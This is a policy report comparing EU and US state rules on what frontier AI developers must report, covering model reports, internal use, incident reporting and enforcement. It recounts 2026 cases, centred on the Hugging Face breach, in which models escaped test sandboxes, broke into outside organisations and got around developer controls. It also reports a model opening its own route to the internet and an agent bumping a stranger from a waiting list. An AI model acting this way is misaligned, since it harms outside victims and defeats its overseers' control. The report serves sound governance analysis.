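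The report must also cover technical developments that change the risks more generally, such as a new way to train a model across many sites, or signs that people can no longer follow a model's written reasoning. An official who read several companies' reports might notice a trend before anyone else outside the industry.

For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to report results selectively. But if a model misbehaves in 5% of a large set of test runs, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would be sensible to do so routinely for the most important tests. The developer must also include any other test run that materially affects the understanding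 of a risk, but this depends on the developer's judgement and honesty.

The report is due by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly supplies an interim version that gives its reasons for proceeding and describes the wider technical developments. People could therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office sees its test results.

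After release, the developer must update the report whenever something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If the cause is a planned change to the model, such as access to new tools, the developer must finish the update before users get the change. For its most capable models, the developer must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it meets the Code's test for being about as safe as an earlier model. The developer must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of the update's approval.

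Developers can redact the model report only where national security law requires it. This exception may matter for American companies because the benchmarks under the federal order of June 2026 are classified. A developer that knew its model's score on those tests presumably could not share the score with the AI Office.

The public sees much less. A developer that follows the Code publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. A company could also try to argue that publication is unnecessary and publish nothing.

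### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission announced 26 of the first signatories to the Code on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, Euronews, 2025). Its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation. No Chinese company was among the first signatories, according to the technology site TechInformed, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the current list.

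The number of signatures is a poor measure of the safety chapter's reach because many signatories do not train models close to the most capable. It matters more which leading developers have not signed.

A developer that has not signed the Code has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such developers compare their own measures with the Code and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. xAI is in this position for transparency and copyright, but not for safety.

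According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet fulfilled every commitment as acting in good faith. However, according to the Code itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Developers that sign the Code promise to deliver a detailed report by a fixed date. Article 55 requires other developers to do comparable work but sets no date for a comparable report, which is one advantage of refusing to sign. The AI Office can ask a non-signatory for almost everything in a model report, but it has to ask, and can do so only after the model is in use, so the Code works best with companies that were already willing to cooperate.

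### What the American states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also relies on a safety framework and a document for each model. A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

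The law requires a company to describe in its framework "how" it approaches each subject, but it sets no standard that the framework has to meet, so a vague answer might be enough. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. The report describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

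A large developer's transparency report summarises the risk assessments and other steps that its framework called for. If the framework is vague and requires little, the report will also contain little. Developers can include all this information in a system card, so those that already published detailed ones may not have had to change much.

A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, and it explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company could therefore release a series of modest improvements without a new report, even though the last version might be far more capable than the first. The Code of Practice handles this better because it requires developers to update the model report before releasing a change that undermines their safety case.

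SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives the published documents some legal weight, but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove any specific claim the law does not require.

#### Summaries of internal use

Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster response agency, summaries of "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default interval is three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the agency in writing, and doesn't need the agency's agreement.

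The law does not say how often a developer must carry out these assessments, or require it to assess each new model before staff start using it. The framework has to explain how the developer manages the risk, so doing nothing would be hard to defend. But a developer with an undemanding framework could comply by sending the agency a short summary of a short assessment. The agency would then have a conclusion about risk without the test results needed to check that conclusion.

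#### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois require much the same documents, though in Illinois the safety framework is due a year later than the transparency report. The delay makes little difference to a company that California also covers, because California already requires it to have a framework. CSIS recounts that legislators in all three states considered requiring outside evaluation, but the requirement was removed from the California and New York bills before they became law.

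### The two systems compared

The table compares developers of the most capable models. The EU column assumes that the developer follows the Code.

| Item | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public summary; more detail for the AI Office on request | Not in the frontier laws; a separate California law requires developers to post documentation of their data |
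| Training compute | Estimate in the notification; details on request | No disclosure |
| Energy use | On request | No disclosure |
| Evaluation results | All relevant results, methods and random samples, in the model report | Published summary, from large developers only |
| Safeguards | Each safeguard and its limitations, in the model report | General approach in the framework; summary of steps taken for the model |
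| Internal use | Described in the model report, normally at release | Periodic summary of risk assessments, from large developers only |
| Main recipient | AI Office | The public; a state agency for internal-use summaries |
| Publicity | Training data summary always; framework and model report in summary, where necessary | Framework and transparency report always, with redactions |

The EU documents also cover more kinds of harm. The state laws are about catastrophic risk, but the Code also includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

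A developer can probably write one safety framework for both systems. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, combines the Code's requirements with those of SB 53. The model documents are harder to merge because the Code's is a confidential case made to an expert regulator, while SB 53's is a public notice.

A regulator with a full model report can question a particular test, which nobody could do from a transparency report. But publication lets competitors, researchers and former employees notice false claims, however many staff the AI Office has. The EU system seems more likely to reveal whether a model is dangerous, provided someone reads the reports. It would be stronger still if the Code required a public summary in every case.

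### Anthropic's Mythos under both systems

What a developer must report depends heavily on the terms of a release, as with Mythos, which Anthropic made available only to a limited group in April 2026. Whether California's law required Anthropic to publish anything about Mythos depends on how many operations its training took, which the company has not disclosed. The law treats Mythos as a frontier model if training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

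In that case, the restricted release would still count as deployment, because a company that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own software is an ordinary user, not an outside evaluator. Anthropic would have had to publish a transparency report by the day the first such company got access. The report would have to include the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments, including the risk of cyberattacks that the model might carry out without meaningful human supervision. The report would not need to include the model's size, its training compute or individual test scores.

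A model report to the AI Office would fill most of those gaps. Officials could see how well Mythos performed on each hacking test, how hard the testers had tried to draw out its full abilities, and samples of its attempts. They would also learn how Anthropic protected the weights, how it had used the model itself, and what improvements it planned. California's emergency agency would see only the summaries about internal use.

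However, the EU duty begins when a model first becomes available on the EU market. If Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, as Anthropic said, the company would not ordinarily owe the AI Office a model report on it, even though the model could find flaws in software that Europeans use. On 12 June, according to CSIS, the US government blocked access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for everyone except American citizens. If the government imposed a similar restriction before a model's release because it considered the model too dangerous to export, that could keep the model out of the EU's reporting system.

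### The gap before release

Developers can use a model for months before they must give anyone a full description of it. Suppose a signatory with no framework decides on 1 March 2027 to train the model from the earlier example, whose training takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Date | Event | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission | Estimated training compute |
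| 12 April | Last day to approve the safety framework | Framework, by 19 April |
| 3 May | Training starts | Nothing new |
| 24 June | Training ends and staff begin using the model | Nothing new |
| 1 September | Release in the EU | Model report, or an interim version with the rest by 22 September |

The company's staff have the model for ten weeks before the AI Office sees a test result. If the company postponed the release until the following March, they would have it for more than eight months. During that time the model might write much of the code for its successor, and someone could steal its weights. The July 2026 security breaches happened during testing, so a report at release would describe them only afterwards.

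The Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout development. They must run quick evaluations at points they choose in advance, for instance whenever training compute reaches a certain level, and should continue development only if the risks are acceptable. But they do not have to send the results to the AI Office until they submit the model report.

Established developers give the AI Office a little more warning. A company's report on its current model must outline its plans for the next six months, including how more advanced models may differ. Together with the framework's forecasts, this outline might show that a much more capable model is coming, although the Code allows for plans to change.

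It is also unclear whether the EU duties begin when staff start using a finished model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market if the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. On this reading, giving engineers a coding assistant based on an unreleased frontier model could trigger all the duties at once.

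The Commission's later guidelines, which set two conditions for counting internal use, seem narrower. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from a professional association for privacy specialists, also notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer would argue that using one model to build the next is research and development. If that argument succeeds, the exclusion would cover the internal use that worries safety researchers most.

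The American internal-use summaries are the only routine reports in either system designed for this period, but they can also arrive late. If a large developer files at the end of each quarter and assesses a new model in early July, California might not receive the summary until 30 September.

There are reasons to wait until a model's release before requiring a report on it. A model changes constantly during training, so an early report could be wrong within weeks, and every extra copy of a sensitive document increases the risk of theft. Most people also face no direct risk from a model they cannot use. These are good arguments against requiring a full report halfway through training, but they are weaker once training has finished and hundreds of employees rely on the model every day.

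A modest change would close much of the gap. Signatories already have to run quick evaluations at set points, so they could send the AI Office a short summary of the results when a model passes a new risk tier or when staff begin using it widely. The American states could similarly require an assessment before extensive internal use, instead of asking for a summary of any assessments the developer has made.

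## Reporting serious incidents

Developers must file most reports at set times, such as at a release or the end of a quarter. Incident reports are due when something goes wrong, so they were the reports most likely to alert an authority to the July 2026 test breaches soon after they happened. Both the EU and California required incident reports that month. California officials concluded that the state's requirement did not cover the best-known breach, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI notified the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

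Governments have little experience with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. By July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted such mandates, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### From the event to the final report

Before an incident can be reported, someone has to notice it and connect it to a model. The developer may see it in its own logs, or a victim may notice it first without knowing whose model is responsible. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, therefore recommends both better ways to trace an AI agent to its developer and rules on which data developers must preserve.

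The developer then decides for itself whether the event meets the legal definition, often before it knows much about what happened. If it wrongly decides that the event does not qualify, the authority may never hear of it.

If the event qualifies, the developer files a first report. Under the EU's Code of Practice, this report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response, and any recommendations for the authorities. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, explains that a developer can leave gaps in the first report as long as it records them. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

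The developer must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. It also covers related patterns the developer found in its monitoring, such as near misses. If a developer learns of a serious cybersecurity breach on 1 March and resolves it on 30 April, it must send the AI Office a first report by 6 March, an update by about 3 April and the final report by 29 June, about four months after it learned of the breach.

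California requires only the first report, with the four brief items described earlier. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report" (statute text on Counsel Stack) but does not have to, so the Office of Emergency Services could still not know the cause of a serious incident months later. The office must review developers' reports, and it or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Members of the public can also report incidents through the office's online portal, but it does not have to review those reports.

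### Definitions and deadlines

The table compares the laws with the two federal bills that contain the most detailed incident duties.

| Law or bill | What a developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Infrastructure: 2 days. Cybersecurity: 5 days. Death: 10 days. Other harms: 15 days |
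| California (SB 53) | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York (RAISE Act), from 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315), from 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours |
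| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Similar to California, but theft of weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Harmful events, near misses, and warning signs such as dangerous capabilities or resistance to shutdown | 7 days |

Article 55 of the AI Act requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue for a different schedule.

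Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software. The Commission published draft guidance on that duty in September 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). This guidance does not govern reports about general-purpose models under Article 55, though commentators sometimes confuse the two duties.

The differences are larger than the table shows. Suppose a user dies after following a chatbot's medical advice. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so the developer of a model with systemic risk would probably have ten days to report the death. In California, the developer would not have to report it, since nobody stole the weights, nobody lost control of the model, and one death is far too few to count as a catastrophe.

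If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights and does nothing visible with them, the Code gives the developer five days to report the theft, and the FRONTIER Act would give it 72 hours. California would not require a report unless someone died or was injured as a result, which might not happen until years after the theft.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. To measure their full ability, it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and it was running the models in an isolated computing environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found no sign that a person had told them to do so.

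Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours during an intrusion into its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

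A fuller account followed in August, when OpenAI published a technical report and METR, a non-profit evaluator, published an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to. According to GovAI, the voluntary investigations of this and other incidents produced concrete lessons for developers, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

Other incidents came to light in different ways:

- In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. OpenAI did not report this to the EU.
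- On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests.
- An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner.
- Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.
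- A model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Anthropic reported this to the government itself and disclosed it in October.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the Australian and Gemini cases, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the visa applications. In all these cases the company decided when and how much to disclose. Australia's government lost a month in which it could have checked the portal itself. Companies might investigate for a few weeks to avoid publishing errors, but that is no reason to delay a brief warning to the victim.

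### Why California's law did not require a report

California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Arnold and Llerena analyze the definition in detail and reach a similar conclusion with less certainty.

The reporting duty applies only to models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving models below it but does not require them to. Outsiders do not know whether any of the OpenAI models passed the threshold. If at least one did, the breach still had to fit one of four clauses for the duty to apply.

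The clause on model weights covers unauthorised access, modification or theft that results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, but nobody is known to have taken OpenAI's weights, and nobody was hurt.

Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which under the law can include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The breach was this kind of attack, but it was far too small to meet the law's minimum for deaths, injuries or damage.

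The loss-of-control clause also requires death or bodily injury. If a developer loses control of a model and the model attacks another company, the developer owes no report under this clause if the attack kills or injures no one.

That leaves deception, the only clause that does not require harm. It has three conditions:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring
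- this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour
- the manner in which it happened demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk

The models got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear whether they deceived anyone. Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may just have used every available means to solve the task, and that public accounts as of July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

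On the second condition, KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text. The test was designed to bring out hacking ability inside a closed environment, and OpenAI does not seem to have planned for an attack on a real company. The exclusion is there so that a developer does not have to report that a model did what it was told to do in a test. In an earlier test, in April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it did. But Mythos then built its own route to the wider internet, which the researcher had not requested, so even that test would not fall clearly within the exclusion.

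Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of mass death, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds something to the potential for catastrophe. But there is a reasonable argument that the breach met the condition. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It would be awkward for the company to claim that the same event did not demonstrate a material increase in risk.

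The larger problem is that a developer may need a full investigation to find out whether a model deceived it or whether the risk has increased. An authority would hope to learn both from the report. A developer that is unsure can wait for its investigation to finish before reporting, and can stop investigating if it expects an unwelcome answer.

Even a clear duty to report would have added little information in this case. If OpenAI learned of its models' role on 21 July, California law would have required it to submit a report by 5 August giving the incident's date, the reason it qualified for reporting, a short description and a note that it involved internal use. OpenAI's public statement had already covered most of that.

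### Whether the EU duty covered an unreleased model

Whether EU law required a report depends on whether the breach was a "serious incident" and whether the duty applied to the models involved. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach met the AI Act's definition, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. By late July, Hugging Face had not established whether the attackers took customer or partner data. If they took personal data, the argument that the breach infringed fundamental rights would be stronger.

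The Commission's guidelines take a broader view and count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. The guidelines do not bind developers, but OpenAI signed the Code, so it had at least promised to report such breaches. OpenAI could still argue that the deadline applies only to breaches that lead to one of the harms in the Act. But it would be strange to set a special deadline for cyberattacks and then exclude an attack because the victim stopped it quickly.

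Views differ on how the EU AI Act applies to models that a developer has not released. The Commission told Tech Policy Press that developers must assess and reduce systemic risk from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also cites an interview with Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, built on ideas such as placing something on the market.

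Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still be covered. This is consistent with the Commission's guidelines on internal use, but testing a model's hacking ability is closer to research than to running a business on it. A developer would therefore rely on the Act's research exemption.

If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, its part in the Hugging Face incident could have triggered OpenAI's duty to report, whatever the status of the unreleased model that was also involved. If a breach involved only an unreleased model, the developer would have a much stronger argument that it had no duty to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

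Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Their statement contradicts Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learnt of the OpenAI case from a blog post, unless he was referring only to the European Parliament. It does not show when the companies gave notice or whether they filed a formal serious incident report.

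The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on the RubyGems incident in May. That acknowledgment is the clearest evidence of how the Commission interprets the law, because the RubyGems incident also began in testing. The case also shows the limits of the reporting duty, since the Commission could not fine anyone until August, and OpenAI apparently told it about an attack that was about to become public but not about one that had attracted less attention.

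Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. On 4 December the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings as early as that month, or in January. These people suggested that the Commission might treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That approach would not depend on the definition of a serious incident, so the proceedings could end without settling what developers must report.

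### The same case under each law

The table applies each definition to the Hugging Face breach. The dates assume that OpenAI learned of its models' role on 21 July, the day it told the public. It must have known somewhat earlier, so the real deadlines would have been earlier too.

| Law or bill | Did the breach qualify? | First report due, if it did |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Yes on the Commission's reading; disputed | 26 July |
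| California | No, according to the state | 5 August |
| New York, had it been in force | Probably not, for the same reasons as in California | 24 July |
| Illinois, had it been in force | Probably not, for the same reasons as in California | 24 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control, if a model exceeded 10²⁶ operations | 24 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, as a warning sign or near miss, if the Secretary of Commerce had already designated the models | 28 July |

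New York and Illinois will have a much shorter deadline than California but share its definition of a reportable incident, so they would learn about the same few events, only sooner. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met that definition. Moran's bill has the longest federal deadline, but it would probably have collected reports of more of the incidents listed above than any of the state laws.

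### What governments did next

In July Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that the work wasn't finished. By September, according to Pho, he was calling it a mistake that California had ended up with a narrower law than SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI also called on California to strengthen SB 53. A wider reporting duty would burden OpenAI relatively little, since it had already disclosed the breach, and would make its competitors disclose theirs.

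On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under existing law on 16 November, alleging that the company had "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state alleges more than 80 incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the claims are based on public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, rather than on a failure to report under SB 53. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company has not answered its detailed questions.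 The office believes the attacks made public so far "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

The suit shows that a state can investigate a developer even if the developer has no duty to report incidents, but mainly after the state has heard of an incident some other way. Hugging Face happened to detect the intrusion and chose to disclose it publicly, but a smaller victim might not have detected or disclosed it.

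Two days after the suit, California released the recommendations that Newsom had ordered. They would expand the range of incidents that developers must report and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In the Hugging Face case, a report would have been due by 23 July, earlier than under any other law or bill in the table. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and require independent testing during training as well as before release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They are not yet law, and legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December.

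The federal government has demanded that AI developers report incidents, though no federal statute requires them to. Hoefer recounts that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day three federal agencies, including NIST and the NSA, published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Companies that depend on federal goodwill may comply with the task force's demand, but a company that ignored it would not obviously break any law.

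### How much developers should have to report

California's definition leaves out most of the events that could help an authority prevent a disaster. Arnold and Llerena argue that if only mass casualties or enormous losses trigger a report, the government will learn little it would not already know. They would base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change the understanding of risk. Reportable events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking ability, and failures of safety or security. A developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if no harm followed.

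GovAI would have reporting rules cover near misses and any incident that a model causes during training, evaluation or internal use. Near misses matter because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Suppose one in 100 model escapes does serious damage. A rule based only on harm would give the authority one report for every 100 escapes, after the damage is done. Including near misses would add 99 reports, which could help the authority notice, for example, that the same kind of test environment keeps failing.

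Under a broad rule, important reports can get lost among trivial ones. To avoid this, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk uses counts infringements of fundamental rights only if they are significant and large in scale, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Reporting rules for frontier models need some such limit too. The Loss of Control Observatory, which began with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute, collects cases in which AI systems ignore instructions or deceive their users. In one, a personal agent in Australia removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a morning class. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, which relays the *Guardian*'s coverage, reports more than 300 cases in July 2026 alone.

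An authority could read that many reports but not investigate them. One person could read 300 reports in about a month, at half an hour each. If each report needed a week's investigation, the authority would need about 75 investigators to keep up. Developers can see far more failures in their own logs than users post online, so a rule that covered every disobedient agent could produce many more reports than the Observatory collects.

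To limit the burden on developers, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting them report most incidents periodically, with some of the information combined and anonymised. When speed matters, developers could send a simple notice and explain the details once they have the problem under control. Arnold and Llerena think an event like the Hugging Face breach may not need a particularly fast report. California's 48-hour deadline would be hard to combine with a much wider definition unless the first notice were very short, since developers could realistically send a two-line message in that time but not an account of whether the model deceived anyone.

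A broad duty could also make developers reluctant to test. OpenAI discovered how far its models could go because it tested them with the usual filters off. If every escape leads to a report, and perhaps a lawsuit, a company might run easier tests or stop looking for the worst behaviour. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in any duty that applies only when a company chooses to assess a risk. They propose a minimum standard of testing, so that a company cannot avoid reports by not looking. The EU is better placed because signatories to the Code already have to test for systemic risks.

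GovAI proposes to pilot "safe harbour" arrangements, which limit the consequences for companies that report early and candidly. Moran's bill would go further by barring most uses of a report against the company that filed it. Such protection is easiest to justify when a developer catches a failure before it affects anyone outside the company, since the authority would otherwise be unlikely to find out. The case is much weaker when a model has attacked another company, because the victim may discover the attack anyway and a developer should not be able to escape responsibility by reporting it first. California's suit against OpenAI may discourage some voluntary disclosures, but that seems a better reason to require reports than to grant immunity.

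A wider list of reportable events would still miss incidents involving smaller models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider one experiment more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 would not require any developer to report an attack that used a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the developer of a downloadable model could not reliably detect such an attack. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting that draws on people other than the largest developers. Victims and security researchers would be obvious sources. California's portal already accepts their reports, and a requirement to review them would be an inexpensive first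 step.

### How many reports authorities have received

Neither California nor the AI Office has yet published the number of reports it has received. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries from 1 January 2027. If developers have read the definition as narrowly as the state did, California's total could be zero, even though Newsom's office counts "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

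The available figures come from public databases. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separately counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. The Loss of Control Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 cases in 2026 as of its July figures, mostly from programmers' posts on the social network X.

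These numbers combine incidents as different as bad outputs and deliberate misuse, and they rise as more people use AI and report problems, so they cannot show whether frontier models are becoming more dangerous. They also depend on what outsiders see, which makes them least useful for understanding tests inside a laboratory, where the July breaches began.

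## How authorities check reports and enforce the duty

Most reports about a model come from the company that would suffer most from bad news about it. To check a report, an authority needs other evidence to compare it with, such as internal documents, its own test results or an employee's account. It also needs the power to penalise false and missing reports. The European Commission has strong legal powers to obtain this evidence, but few staff to use them. In the United States, state attorneys general can seek penalties and a federal consumer agency can demand documents, but the federal centre that tests models cannot compel companies to act.

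### From a question to a fine

The AI Office usually starts by holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes these dialogues as its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The Office had held such dialogues for a year before it gained the power to compel answers in August 2026.

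The mildest formal step is a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request can cover the documentation that a developer must already keep and anything else needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. A developer may have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

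If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member state representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also go directly to an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. It can ask for the same access the developer's own employees have, and for more if the evaluation requires it. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise the developer could see which dangers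 officials were looking for and prepare its defence, or adjust the model, before the evaluation was finished.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the past 12 months, but a contract does not automatically disqualify them. This flexibility is practical because people often learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that make them.

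The next power is to order changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can require a developer to:

- meet its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU
- reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

The first item refers to Articles 53 and 54 but not to Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. If a developer failed to report one, the Commission could request information and fine the developer, but it could not use that item to order the developer to file the report. Before the Commission issues an order, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, though it can reopen proceedings if the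 developer breaks them.

The procedural rules let the Commission impose interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. It must first find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, so it could not use these measures against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. A developer might challenge the power itself, because Article 93 does not mention interim measures and the Act authorises the Commission to set arrangements only for evaluations and fines.

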